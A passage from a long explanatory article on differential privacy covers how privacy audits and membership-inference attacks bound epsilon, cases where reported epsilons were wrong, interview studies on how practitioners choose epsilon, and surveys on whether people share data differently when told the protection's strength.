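Pretraining has a similar effect. A developer first trains a model on data labeled public, which does not count toward epsilon, and adds noise only when adapting the model to private data. In some experiments the two datasets overlap, as when researchers pretrain on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10, another set of everyday photographs, as private. The reported epsilon then excludes whatever the model had already learned about the duplicated images. Even when the pretraining data is labeled public, people may object if a language model repeats their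 contact details in a context they never expected.

A published epsilon may not cover every step or every person. Facebook released statistics on shared web links with an epsilon of 1.69, which covers 96.6% of users; the most active users have weaker protection. That value also leaves out two supporting calculations, one of which selects the links that enough people had shared to be included.

Better accounting, as in the earlier hospital example, differs from all of these because the unit, the data and the observer stay the same. A reader who sees only that epsilon fell from 8 to 2 cannot tell whether the cause was better accounting or one of the others.

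### How a privacy audit works

Because a proved epsilon depends heavily on these choices, researchers also try to measure leakage directly. In a privacy audit, they run a membership inference attack on a system whose training they control.

1. The auditor writes a test record, known as a canary, that the model could not know from any other source, such as a random string of words.
2. The auditor trains the model many times and includes the canary in half of the runs.
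3. For each finished model, an attack computes a score, usually how well the model predicts the canary, and answers "present" if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. The auditor counts how often the attack answers "present" when the canary was there (the true positive rate, TPR) and when it was not (the false positive rate, FPR).

The limit on an attacker's error rates described earlier means that TPR can be at most e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

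ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the attack labels 200 of the first group and 10 of the second as containing it. The ratio of these rates is 20, which has a natural logarithm of 3.0. Some of that difference may be luck, so the auditor replaces each rate with a cautious estimate. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false positive rate is at most 1.8%, which gives an epsilon of at least 2.3. A developer's claim of 1 would therefore almost certainly be false, but the audit would neither confirm nor refute a claim of 8.

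The number of runs limits how large an epsilon an audit can demonstrate. Even if the attack had made no mistakes in those 2,000 runs, the auditor could only have concluded, at 95% confidence, that epsilon was at least 5.6. An attack with a false positive rate of 0.37% still has a 2.5% chance of producing no false positives in 1,000 trials, so the auditor could not rule out a rate that high. By the same calculation, demonstrating an epsilon of 8 takes about 11,000 runs of each kind, and an epsilon of 20 takes nearly two billion. A low audit result for a system with a large epsilon is therefore partly due to the limited number of runs.

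Training a large model thousands of times is also too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that trains the model only once. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, an attack guesses which canaries were included. Under pure differential privacy, the expected fraction of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an epsilon of 1. If the attack gets 900 out of 1,000 right, epsilon is at least about 2. This bound is usually looser than the one many separate runs would give.

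### What do attackers achieve?

Jayaraman and Evans (2019) made the first well-known comparison of proved and measured privacy in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks on images and shopping records, with epsilons from 0.01 to 1,000, and attacked each model. The theorems allowed far more leakage than the attacks detected. No setting gave both an accurate model and a meaningful guarantee, and the settings with strong guarantees made the models useless.

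One explanation is that the proof assumes a stronger attacker than most real ones. It has to hold against somebody who knows every other record, chooses the most vulnerable target and, in the usual analysis of machine learning, sees every intermediate version of the model during training. Most attackers see only the finished model. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. When their auditor could observe all the intermediate updates, the measured epsilon came close to the proved one, even on ordinary datasets, so the proof overstates the risk from such an attacker only slightly. The size of the gap in practice depends on what the developer reveals.

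There is also good evidence for the alternative explanation, that the attacks are still poor. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda et al., 2025) introduced better canaries for language models that developers adapt to new data. The first test was on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained without differential privacy. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 4.2% of the inserted records with an earlier kind of canary and 49.6% with the new kind. These rates give epsilons of 1.4 and 3.9 under the bound above, ignoring sampling error. An auditor using the old canaries might have thought that training without any protection leaked about as much as a respectable privacy budget allows.

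Panda and colleagues audited a model with a proved epsilon of 4 and, without access to the intermediate updates, measured an epsilon of about 1. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate could detect up to 55% of the people in the training data at an epsilon of 4, and up to 2.7% at an epsilon of 1. The audit suggests that the model leaked far less than its guarantee allowed, at least to the best attack then available.

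In a simpler test, Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google detected no memorisation. This is reassuring about verbatim copying, but it is little evidence against membership inference, since an attacker may be able to tell that a text was in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it.

Ted concludes from the evidence that differential privacy protects surprisingly well against practical attacks even when epsilon is large, though researchers have limited data and do not fully understand why. Part of the reason may be the number of possible outputs. In the earlier example of 200 noisy answers about a browsing history, an observer could do barely better than guessing at an epsilon of 8. Cyffers cites similar results for attempts to reconstruct whole training records, which seem to fail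 when epsilon is small compared with the number of features in the data.

For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 13 data privacy specialists rated a series of statements over three rounds. The panel agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that publishers should test differentially private synthetic data with the same attacks as any other synthetic data.

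But attack results need a threshold too. Pilgram and colleagues proposed one for membership inference, a score of 0.2 on a scale that compares the attacker with someone who guesses. It was the only one of their eleven statements for which the panel settled on "uncertain". Replacing epsilon with a measured success rate gives people a more familiar quantity, but they must still decide what rate is acceptable. It also loses the theorem's main advantage, covering attacks nobody has invented yet.

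For the deployments in the table, budgets between about 2 and 10 probably reduce what known attacks can reveal, often by a lot. The noise provides this protection even if the theorem cannot account for it. But a large epsilon cannot guarantee that a better attack will fail. This matters more for a dataset of trafficking victims, which outsiders can keep attacking for decades, than for emoji counts.

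### When the claimed epsilon was false

An audit can prove that a reported epsilon is wrong, but never that it is correct. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined the open-source code for a new training method reported to combine an epsilon of 0.21 with high accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with a canary and 100,000 without it. Their attack had a true positive rate of 4.9% and a false positive rate of 0.17%.

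An attacker with those rates misses 95% of the canaries, but the ratio between the two rates is about 28, and an epsilon of 0.21 permits a ratio of at most 1.23. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, epsilon had to be at least 2.79, so the theorem proved for the method did not hold for the code.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) identified a more widespread error. The standard proof for private machine learning assumes that the program picks each batch of training records at random, independently of earlier batches. Many developers shuffle the records once and work through them in order, because this is faster, but still report the epsilon from the standard proof. Audits showed that some of these models leaked up to four times as much, measured in epsilon, as their developers had reported.

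Some mistakes in a reported epsilon can be found by checking the calculation, without an attack. The American energy company OhmConnect shared statistics from household electricity meters with a published epsilon of 0.843. The program used a random sample of 12.4% of the data, which strengthens privacy because most people's records are not in the sample. The technical paper's figure came from multiplying the original epsilon of 6.8 by 0.124. Ted redid the calculation with the correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 · (e^6.8 − 1)), which gives 4.72. The paper also describes a more complicated sampling method to which the formula may not apply, in which case the epsilon is still 6.8. He could correct the figure only because the paper included the calculation, since the published statistics would have looked the same under any of the three values.

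## How do the people who deploy differential privacy choose epsilon?

An organisation can calculate epsilon correctly and still choose a poor value. Public documents often don't explain the choice. Khavkin and Toch found no stated reason for 25% of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers they reviewed. The remaining choices were based on regulation or common practice, made by adjusting epsilon until the results were useful, or arbitrary. Some stated reasons don't explain why a particular value was chosen. LinkedIn justified an epsilon of 4.5 for estimates of its members' race and ethnicity by the need for comprehensive and useful information, which would justify 3 or 6 equally well.

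Interviews reveal more about how practitioners choose epsilon, but they can blur three separate problems. A practitioner may not understand what epsilon puts a limit on. They may understand it but have no rule for choosing a value. Or they may know how to choose a protective value but work for an employer who rewards accuracy. Training would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't change what the employer rewards.

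### Four ways of choosing

Dwork and colleagues carried out the earliest of these studies. Between July and October 2016 they telephoned 11 people at seven organisations, every one they then knew to be using differential privacy. Three of the organisations were technology companies, and the rest worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. The calls lasted about two hours and covered why the organisation had adopted the method, what data it held, the unit of privacy, any limit on total privacy loss, how it had set the parameters and who had taken part in that decision.

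The interviewees were engineers, scientists, researchers and directors who had worked on the systems. Nobody tested whether they could interpret epsilon, but they could explain their systems in detail. They described four ways of choosing epsilon.

- Simulation: the team tried different settings until the results were useful enough for its product.
- Anchoring: the team started from an earlier system and calculated the epsilon that would make the new one equally useful.
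- A threat model: the team worked out what an attacker might learn and chose an epsilon that would prevent it.
- Arbitrary choice: the team picked a value and admitted that it had no particular reason.

The team with the threat model first asked how often the facts it collected change and how they are distributed. From this it estimated the odds that someone could identify a person, allowing for repeated reports about the same people. It set epsilon to give the protection it wanted, and only then checked the accuracy. The results were more accurate than necessary, so the team sampled less data.

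According to Dwork and colleagues, this was the only approach that put privacy ahead of usefulness. Simulation and anchoring both start from the accuracy the organisation wants and accept whatever epsilon follows. Anchoring also repeats any mistake in the earlier system, whose epsilon may have been arbitrary.

One organisation arbitrarily chose a total epsilon of 0.1, while another was considering 1, 2 or 4 for a year of data. An epsilon of 0.1 lets one person's data raise the probability of a result by at most 11%, while an epsilon of 4 lets it rise up to 55-fold. If the two budgets covered similar units, the organisation that chose arbitrarily promised far more privacy. Without a threat model, it couldn't know whether it had given up accuracy for no benefit.

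In some of the organisations, the push for differential privacy had come from the engineering and research departments rather than the legal and privacy departments. One privacy team suspected that it wouldn't work because it "sounded too much like magic". Interviewees at three organisations had trouble explaining the privacy budget to colleagues, including why nobody could query the data once the budget had run out. These colleagues were persuaded by simulations with sliders, not by theorems. Such simulations show that the noisy results stay close to the true ones, so people can approve a system without understanding what an attacker could learn from it.

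### Choosing without understanding

Unlike the specialists in 2016, who could at least explain epsilon, the 19 participants in *Don't Look at the Data!* (Sarathy, Song and colleagues, 2023) had no direct experience of differential privacy. Nine were academic social scientists and ten were curators of research data archives. They thought aloud while using DP Creator, a prototype tool for publishing statistics with differential privacy, and then answered questions. Some played the role of a depositor, who owns the data and sets the privacy parameters, and others played an analyst, who works within a privacy budget the depositor has set.

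Participants understood that the budget was limited and that allocating more of it to one statistic made that statistic more accurate. They struggled with the reasons for their choices and the consequences. One participant considered income sensitive and entered an unnecessarily wide range for it, hoping to hide the true values. A wider range makes the tool add more noise, but the guarantee stays at the chosen epsilon. Another said they would accept the defaults because they were not a specialist. A third found epsilon easier than delta, which they called abstract. Participants who knew more statistics were comfortable with the general idea but wanted more technical detail before using the tool on real data.

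The tool's designers set the defaults. A depositor could pick a security level for the dataset, and the prototype converted it to preset parameters. For data whose exposure could cause "material harm", epsilon was 1 and delta was one in a million. Sarathy and colleagues considered these values reasonable but noted that experts had not agreed on how to choose them. Depositors who used the defaults could therefore choose a description of harm they understood instead of a value for epsilon.

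Several participants were afraid of making a mistake. One predicted that researchers without training would avoid the tool for fear of misusing it and damaging their careers. An archivist wanted legal advice before offering it to anyone. The sessions are better evidence of what participants understood than of how they would choose epsilon, because the researchers running the study required an epsilon of 0.1 when participants used real data.

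Most companies have never had to choose an epsilon. For *Lessons Learned*, Garrido, Liu and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners between November 2021 and August 2022. The practitioners worked at nine companies that had not adopted differential privacy, five in the European Union and four in the United States. Nineteen were analysts, and five were data stewards, who decide which analysts may see which datasets. Only two of the analysts were at all familiar with differential privacy. The interviewers explained it briefly and asked mostly about everyday work, so the study did not test whether anyone could interpret an epsilon.

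These companies protected data by removing names, shortening GPS coordinates, grouping ages into bands and restricting access. At the larger ones, stewards usually asked analysts about their purpose before approving a request. None could measure how much privacy these measures achieved. They relied on their experience of what complied with the law.

### Specialists without a rule

For *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy*, Panavas, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had worked on real deployments. Seven were specialists in differential privacy, five were responsible for protecting the data, three were experts in the data's subject matter, and three were managers. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and were mainly about charts. Five other practitioners later checked the resulting account of how a deployment proceeds.

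Two of the managers said they used charts to choose epsilon. One compared line graphs of how many counties met a quality threshold at different levels of privacy, and used them to judge roughly which values to pick. The other plotted accuracy against epsilon and looked for the bend in the curve, beyond which a larger epsilon adds little accuracy.

For a simple count, the position of the bend in the curve of error against epsilon depends on the chart's units, so choosing epsilon at the bend is less objective than it looks. If the chart shows the typical error of Laplace noise in people, which is 1/ε, the curve falls at a rate of one person per unit of epsilon when epsilon is 1, and flattens after that. If it shows the same error as a percentage of a town of 10,000, the curve falls at a rate of one percentage point per unit of epsilon when epsilon is 0.1. Neither chart shows what an attacker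 could learn.

These managers had the authority to choose epsilon, but interviewees described a split between authority and expertise. One said that only technical people really understand differential privacy, and that policy people are "the least equipped to actually make decisions" although the decisions are theirs. Others reported that people without a technical background often misinterpreted the parameters. An organisation that employs experts in differential privacy can therefore still leave the choice of epsilon to people who don't understand it.

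More recent studies suggest that expertise doesn't provide a rule for choosing epsilon either. For a study of a registry prototype, Nanayakkara and colleagues recruited 16 practitioners, 14 of whom had doctorates. The participants rated their own familiarity with differential privacy at a median of 5 out of 5. In sessions of about an hour, they looked up a deployment they knew, picked out good and poor examples, and planned a new deployment.

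The practitioners interpreted epsilon much as a specialist should. They usually considered the unit of privacy when judging it, and one warned that a guarantee for each day of a user's data eventually becomes meaningless for someone who keeps contributing data. Some still found the values hard to assess. One said that certain values would give "garbage utility", but the registry rarely reported how useful the results were. Another wanted to know what risk each organisation had feared and what accuracy it had needed, because the entries listed design choices without the reasons for them.

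When participants planned a new deployment, they based their choices on similar existing ones, though they disagreed about what made a deployment similar. Dwork and colleagues had found the same anchoring nine years earlier. Here it was partly a result of the task, which was to use a registry of past deployments. But it still shows a possible drawback of publishing epsilons, because if everyone copies existing deployments, a value can become standard without anyone having justified it.

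Between May and August 2024, Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists at 10 organisations for *We Need a Standard* (2025). They asked the narrower question of which parameters a deployment should disclose. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) reported that there was still no standard approach to choosing epsilon, partly because practitioners may struggle to understand the guarantee.

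National statistical offices have the same difficulty. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) recommends choosing epsilon within the Five Safes, a framework that considers the data, the published outputs, the people who use them, their projects and the setting in which they work. For instance, a sensitive dataset calls for a smaller epsilon, and a larger one may be acceptable if the users are trustworthy. The paper also argues that a public body's choice should reflect public opinion. These considerations are sensible, but the paper doesn't convert them into a value for epsilon, and it calls for more real examples of rigorously chosen privacy budgets.

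### Incentives that favour accuracy

An organisation may abandon even a good rule if it notices inaccurate results more readily than privacy losses. Garrido and colleagues asked analysts how much accuracy they would give up for differential privacy. Those doing exploratory work hardly minded noise, while some who worked on errors, quality or finance needed exact figures. The others wanted about 98% accuracy on average, and none would accept less than 95%. One analyst explained that pay depends on performance and that "you are not allowed to be wrong". The stewards worried about misuse and leaks but had no comparable figure for privacy.

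The epsilon needed to meet a 98% accuracy target depends on the size of the groups in a report. With Laplace noise, keeping the typical error of a count to 2% requires an epsilon of 50 divided by the count. For a group of 5,000 people that is 0.01, which is very strong protection. For a group of 50 it is 1, and for a group of 10 it is 5. An organisation that applies the same accuracy target to every row of a table therefore needs an epsilon large enough for its smallest group.

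Khavkin and Toch describe a Microsoft algorithm for suggesting email replies. Researchers at the company tested it with epsilons from 0.5 to 4 and used 3 as the representative value, but the product shipped with 4, the maximum under the company's policy for private machine learning. Raising epsilon from 3 to 4 nearly tripled the permitted change in probability, from a factor of 20 to a factor of 55, though Khavkin and Toch call it a 33% weakening. Without the policy, the value might have been higher. The case is consistent with pressure for accuracy, although the sources don't establish why the team chose the maximum.

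Their example of a product with a smaller epsilon is less clear. Google tested a system for its Trends service at an epsilon of 6 for each user, then deployed it at 2 for each query, so someone who makes four different queries can reach a total of 8.

How organisations approve releases may also push epsilon upwards. In the process that Panavas and colleagues describe, subject experts check whether they can still do their analyses with the noisy data, and if they can't, the team adjusts the parameters and tries again. The people whose records are in the dataset can't demand changes in this way. Staff responsible for the data are supposed to protect them, but when Panavas and colleagues refer to the "public", they mean the people who use the published results. Khavkin and Toch found no deployment in which data subjects expressed their own privacy preferences.

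Dwork and colleagues also attributed their interviewees' preference for usefulness to organisational incentives. This is plausible, but a team may also tune for accuracy because it is the only quantity the team knows how to measure. It isn't always possible to tell from the interviews whether a team doesn't care about privacy or has no method for judging it.

### How far can a hundred interviews be trusted?

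The six interview studies involved about 100 people, some of whom may have taken part in more than one. Most of the researchers recruited through their professional contacts. Three of the studies also recruited from the community around OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project where the team behind the registry study works. In the study of companies without differential privacy, 15 of the 24 interviewees worked for one corporation.

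Dwork and colleagues included every user of differential privacy they knew of in 2016, but they would have missed a company that used it quietly. A company that had chosen its epsilon recklessly would also have had little reason to discuss it with Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. If this selection had any effect, companies probably chose epsilon less carefully than the interviews suggest.

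Samples like these can show that some people choose epsilon in a particular way, but not how common that is. Dwork and colleagues do not report how many of the seven organisations used each method. Khavkin and Toch found a similar mixture of reasons in a much larger set of published documents, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Cyffers's defence of epsilon

Cyffers argues that researchers should stop presenting the choice of epsilon as a weakness of differential privacy, because the difficulty lies in estimating privacy risk and any rigorous method would face it. People misjudged that risk long before differential privacy existed. For example, data holders thought removing names was enough until Latanya Sweeney showed that a postal code, birth date and sex could single out 87% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Whether a disclosure does harm also depends on who receives the information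 and under what conditions, which no single number can express.

Cyffers compares epsilon with the accuracy of a classifier. Most users couldn't say how accurate a classifier must be for a given task, so experts work it out, yet nobody concludes that accuracy is a bad measure. For epsilon, the order of magnitude and what the budget covers matter more than the exact value.

Cyffers also thinks that it does harm to complain that nobody knows how to set epsilon. Newcomers who hear this may wait until the problem is solved, or turn to methods that seem more straightforward but protect nobody. One example is InstaHide, a technique for disguising training data. People continued to claim that it protected privacy after other researchers had shown how to reconstruct the data. Confusion about epsilon can also help a company advertise a deployment that offers very little privacy.

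The interviews support the central claim about risk. The nine companies that didn't use differential privacy had no epsilon to set, but they still couldn't measure how private their data was. For the team that had a threat model in 2016, the hardest work was estimating what an attacker could learn, which it did before choosing epsilon.

But some of the difficulty does come from the definition. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, point out that the people affected may care more about the total chance that someone will learn a secret than about the extra risk that epsilon limits, and more about attackers with ordinary knowledge than about the worst case. One dispute was over whether using census statistics to infer a person's race from their surname violates privacy. Advocates of differential privacy say it doesn't, because the inference doesn't depend on that person's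 own census answers, but others say it does. An official who thinks it does may understand the risk and still be unable to express that concern as an epsilon.

The comparison with accuracy is weak because users of an inaccurate classifier eventually see its mistakes, while an organisation whose epsilon gives weak protection may notice nothing unless someone attacks its data and discloses the attack. The comparison also assumes that experts choose epsilon, but managers and policy staff often do.

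Cyffers is probably right that the difference between an epsilon of 1.0 and one of 1.2 rarely matters, but practitioners' choices differ by much more than that. The budgets in the 2016 interviews differed by a factor of up to 40, and the medians in Khavkin and Toch's review differed by even more. These organisations don't agree on even the order of magnitude, and it would be a great improvement if they did.

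There is little evidence that complaints about epsilon drive people to worse methods. The companies that Garrido and colleagues studied did use weaker methods, but almost none of their interviewees had heard enough about differential privacy to be put off by epsilon. The researcher who expected colleagues to avoid DP Creator fits the claim better, though that fear was about misusing the tool in general. Cyffers names unsafe methods but no organisation that adopted one because epsilon seemed too hard to set. The argument is stronger as advice to an organisation that is still deciding. If it rejects differential privacy for this reason and merely removes names, it still exposes people to a privacy risk, with no theorem limiting that risk.

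## Do people act differently when they are told epsilon?

Data subjects rarely have a say in epsilon, but they often decide whether to share their data. If they understood the protection, they would presumably share more when epsilon is small and less when it is large. Researchers have tested this in surveys that vary the description of the protection, its strength or both. Most of these surveys translate epsilon into more familiar terms, such as the chance of a leak, so they test whether people respond to the strength of the protection rather than to the number itself.

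### What people expect from the words "differential privacy"

Most people who come across differential privacy read a sentence or two about it in a company announcement or news article that doesn't mention epsilon. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) presents two online surveys, of 2,424 people in the United States, on the effect of such sentences. Respondents imagined either that a friend had asked for their salary for a pay transparency project or that their doctor had asked for their medical records for research.

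In the survey about risk, 1,216 respondents picked the kinds of leak they would want to know more about before sharing their data. About 60% picked the data being passed on to other organisations, 52% a hack, and 41% published charts that revealed their information. The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to be told that the risk of a leak they had picked was zero, about the same as the risk of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or higher. Among people who worried about hacks, the odds of sharing (the number who would share divided by the number who wouldn't) were 3.0 times as high in the zero-risk group as in the high-risk group. For leaks through published charts, the ratio was 1.5, which could have been due to chance.

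In the central model, epsilon limits only the risk that published results will reveal someone's information. Fewer people worried about this risk than about hacking, and changing it had no clear effect on their decisions.

For the other survey, the researchers collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic papers, and condensed them into six short ones. Each of the 1,208 respondents read one of the six or none. One description included the claim that people incur "almost no risk by joining the dataset". Reading that description increased the odds of believing that hackers could not get the data by a factor of 2.6. That belief is correct in the local model, where each device adds noise, but wrong in the central model, and none of the six descriptions specified which model applied.

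The descriptions raised expectations, but none clearly changed people's willingness to share. Compared with no description, the odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48, and the largest had a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 2.29. With about 170 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

According to Cummings and colleagues, an earlier explanation study by Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that people became more willing to give an app sensitive details, such as their income or drug use, when they learned that differential privacy would protect them. But Xiong and colleagues mostly used longer descriptions and excluded anyone who twice failed to answer questions about the text. Their result therefore applies to people who had to study an explanation, while Cummings and colleagues tested people who had read a sentence once.

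Better descriptions can correct the mistake about hackers. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tested several descriptions in a survey of 698 people. Labels modelled on nutrition labels, listing who could and could not see a person's data, were a promising way to set accurate expectations. Adding a short explanation of how the method works also increased trust. The researchers assumed a small epsilon throughout, so an organisation with a very large one could presumably use the same text and gain the same trust.

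### Browsing histories and flip rates

Smart and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to test whether vague descriptions could serve as privacy theatre, protection that looks meaningful but isn't. Xiong and colleagues had treated increased sharing as a sign of a good explanation, but Smart and colleagues argued that a good explanation should make people share less when the protection is poor.

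In a preliminary experiment, 365 people each read one of four explanations of the method in the browsing history example described earlier, in which software flips each of 200 yes/no answers with a fixed probability. Participants rated their own understanding highly, but averaged between 27% and 35% on the comprehension questions, depending on the explanation. Most (59%) knew that a thief who stole the data could not be certain which websites a person had visited. Only 29% knew that the researchers could not be certain either, perhaps because it seems odd to hide information from the people you are giving it to.

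The main experiment had 308 participants, with flip rates of 1%, 25% and 49%. Each participant read one of three texts. A passage from Uber did not mention epsilon. A passage adapted from Apple gave the value of epsilon without explaining it. A third text, written for the study, gave the approximate number of the 200 answers that would change, for example 98 at the highest flip rate.

Before reading about the protection, participants said whether they would be willing to share their browsing history. Afterwards, they were asked to share it, and those who agreed saw a progress bar for a fake upload. At first 64% were willing, and 76% gave the same answer both times. Neither the flip rate nor the text had a significant effect.

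Of the 73 people who changed their minds, more switched from yes to no than from no to yes. The explanations may have discouraged them, but so may the fact that only the later request seemed real. One participant withdrew because an upload felt "daunting". Since every group read some explanation, the experiment can't separate these causes.

Participants' reasons help explain why the flip rate mattered so little. Across both experiments, 82 people said they had nothing to hide, 66 wanted to help the researchers and 46 trusted them or the survey platform. Only 40 said the privacy protection had reassured them.

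The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, though. Only a third of participants, about 34 for each flip rate, read the text that made the rate meaningful. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more in willingness to share. But a larger replication by Smart and colleagues did not support their hypotheses either, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation.

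### The employee and the feared manager

Nanayakkara and colleagues surveyed 963 people in the United States and found that people respond to the strength of the protection. Respondents imagined being the employee from the earlier example, who wants to report feeling unsupported. The survey warned that the manager might retaliate with a bad review, extra work or an attempt to fire the employee, and over 75% of respondents said they were concerned about retaliation.

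The researchers used epsilons of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 4, but nobody saw these numbers or the term "differential privacy". Respondents saw the protection in one of three forms:

- a sentence giving the odds, for example that 61 out of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered no if they took part, and 39 if they did not;
- the same odds with a grid of 100 icons;
- five sample reports that the manager might receive if they took part, and five if they did not.

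Control groups had either no protection or a description adapted from Xiong and colleagues that left out epsilon.

Each increase of 1 in epsilon multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.89), so the odds fell by more than half as epsilon rose from 0.1 to 4. At that rate, if 60% of people would share at an epsilon of 0.1, about 40% would share at 4.

The form of the explanation also mattered, and the sample reports, which people understood worst, raised sharing most. Two true/false questions tested whether respondents understood the risk. The odds of a higher score were 7.6 times as great with the icon grid as with the sample reports. Compared with the description that left out epsilon, the sample reports nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing, while the two forms that stated the odds roughly doubled them. A company that chose among the three by how much data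 each brought in would have picked the sample reports.

A possible reason is that the sample reports made the noise look more protective than it was. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise has a typical size of 2, while the employee's answer changes the count by 1. Five random reports with that answer look much like five without it, so a respondent might conclude that the manager could learn nothing, even though the manager would guess the employee's answer correctly 61 times in 100.

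### Why do the two experiments seem to disagree?

The browsing experiment found no effect of epsilon, although it tested a wider range of protection than the manager survey, from nearly random answers to nearly accurate ones. The range tested therefore can't explain why epsilon mattered only in the survey.

The stakes were probably the most important difference. Nearly two thirds of the browsing participants were willing to give their data to university researchers before hearing about any protection. Stronger noise could not change the decision of people who had already agreed, and weaker noise gave them little reason to withdraw if they felt they had nothing to hide. The imaginary employee could lose a job if a manager guessed their secret.

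The format probably also contributed. Saying that 98 answers will change describes what the software does, but readers have to work out for themselves what anyone could learn from the result. Respondents in the manager survey were given odds that described what would follow from each choice.

Hypothetical choices may also exaggerate the effect of epsilon. Smart and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's sense of risk predicted what they said they would disclose better than it predicted what they did disclose. Real employees might therefore respond less to epsilon than the odds ratio of 0.81 suggests. The browsing participants, however, had committed to an answer before they read about the protection, and some may have stuck to it to be consistent.

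No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The browsing experiment is better evidence of behaviour, but it only shows how people in a paid online survey respond when academics ask for data that many participants did not consider sensitive. The manager survey shows what people say they would do when a specific person might punish them and somebody has worked out the odds for that situation. Neither study tested a real choice with high stakes, where a misunderstood epsilon could do the most harm.

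### Do later experiments settle it?

Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, looked for the epsilon at which people stop sharing. They asked 311 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, to imagine giving a non-profit organisation their medical records or a month of chat messages. Each person made 225 choices. The refusal rate rose closely in line with epsilon, and the fitted curve reached 50% at an epsilon of 1.12. This 50% threshold was 2.09 for medical records and only 0.17 for chats, although the researchers had expected people to be more protective of medical data.

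Participants never saw epsilon, so these thresholds don't directly measure what the public thinks of it. Participants read that misuse could occur in "1 out of" some number of cases, which the researchers calculated from epsilon and the size of the dataset. The formula assumes an attacker who, with no information from the output, would have a 1 in n chance of guessing correctly among n people. The same epsilon therefore looked safer in a larger dataset, and the threshold rose from 0.31 for 10,000 people to 4.54 for 10 million.

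The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. At an epsilon of 1.12, an observer who starts out 50% sure of something about a person may become 75% sure. Participants who read that might have refused much sooner. Making 225 choices in which little except one number changes also encourages people to react to that number.

People may give privacy less weight when they can see how protecting it changes their text. In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues, 2025), 721 people imagined sending messages about their health to ChatGPT or to a chatbot for booking medical appointments. A slider showed each message in five versions, from the original to a heavily altered one. Participants scored high on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns, yet they kept the original in 59% of the 7,210 choices and picked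 the most private version in 2%.

The readability of the altered text affected participants' choices more than the sensitivity of the message. Participants chose more protection when the software produced natural sentences than when it replaced words one by one and garbled the text. This is surprising because they would not need to read the altered text. The instructions explained that the changes affected only the stored copy, not the chatbot's reply. Some of the 59% may reflect inertia, since the slider started at the original. Meisenbacher and colleagues also matched the different methods' versions by their similarity to the original, so the same slider position meant an epsilon of 3 with one method and 1,400 with another.

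All of this evidence comes from surveys. No company or public body appears to have run a field experiment in which it told users different values of epsilon and recorded whether they kept sharing their data. The fake upload of browsing histories is the closest substitute.

### People who analyse protected data

Analysts who use protected data have a different problem, because the noise affects their results. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily page views by country in two protected versions. One rounds each count up to the next hundred and leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer. The other uses differential privacy. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues watched 15 experienced data analysts work with both. Only three were at all familiar with the definition of differential privacy.

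The researchers wrote documentation for the analysts that gave a margin of error in page views. In the differentially private version, the true count lies within 35.7 views of the published one 95% of the time. Fourteen of the 15 analysts correctly stated the uncertainty of a single count when asked.

Then they had to do the same for a page's average over ten days. With differential privacy, the errors are independent and partly cancel out, so the margin shrinks by a factor of √10, to about 11 views. Rounding makes every count too high by up to 99 views, so the errors don't cancel out and the average could be too high by just as much. Only three analysts worked out how both margins behave. Several thought the errors would build up, and one compared them to interest in a savings account. Privacy losses do build up over ten days, but the error of an average does not. So even a parameter in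 a familiar unit can mislead people when they have to combine several values.

Several analysts also found the differentially private data more useful and wrongly suspected that it was therefore less private than the other version. Triedman and colleagues describe an attack that shows why a cut-off and rounding may protect less than they seem to. An attacker uses bots to view an obscure page exactly 1,000 times in every country, then emails the target a link to it. If the target opens the link, the page passes the cut-off and appears in the rounded data for the target's country. Differential privacy adds random noise, which makes one extra view hard to detect.

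Some analysts preferred differential privacy because of its reputation. One said they could cite hundreds of papers in its favour, and another said it "sounds sexier". Both reasons would apply equally to a dataset with an epsilon of 20. Others had statistical reasons, such as the known distribution of the noise. The analysts generally grew more comfortable with the differentially private data as they worked with it.

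They accepted the noise partly because they had never treated page views as exact. Bots, redirects and repeat visits already distort the counts, and one analyst said that failing to correct for redirects could change the data by up to 25%. People who regard their figures as exact counts would probably find deliberate noise much harder to accept.

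## What happened when the US census used a published epsilon?

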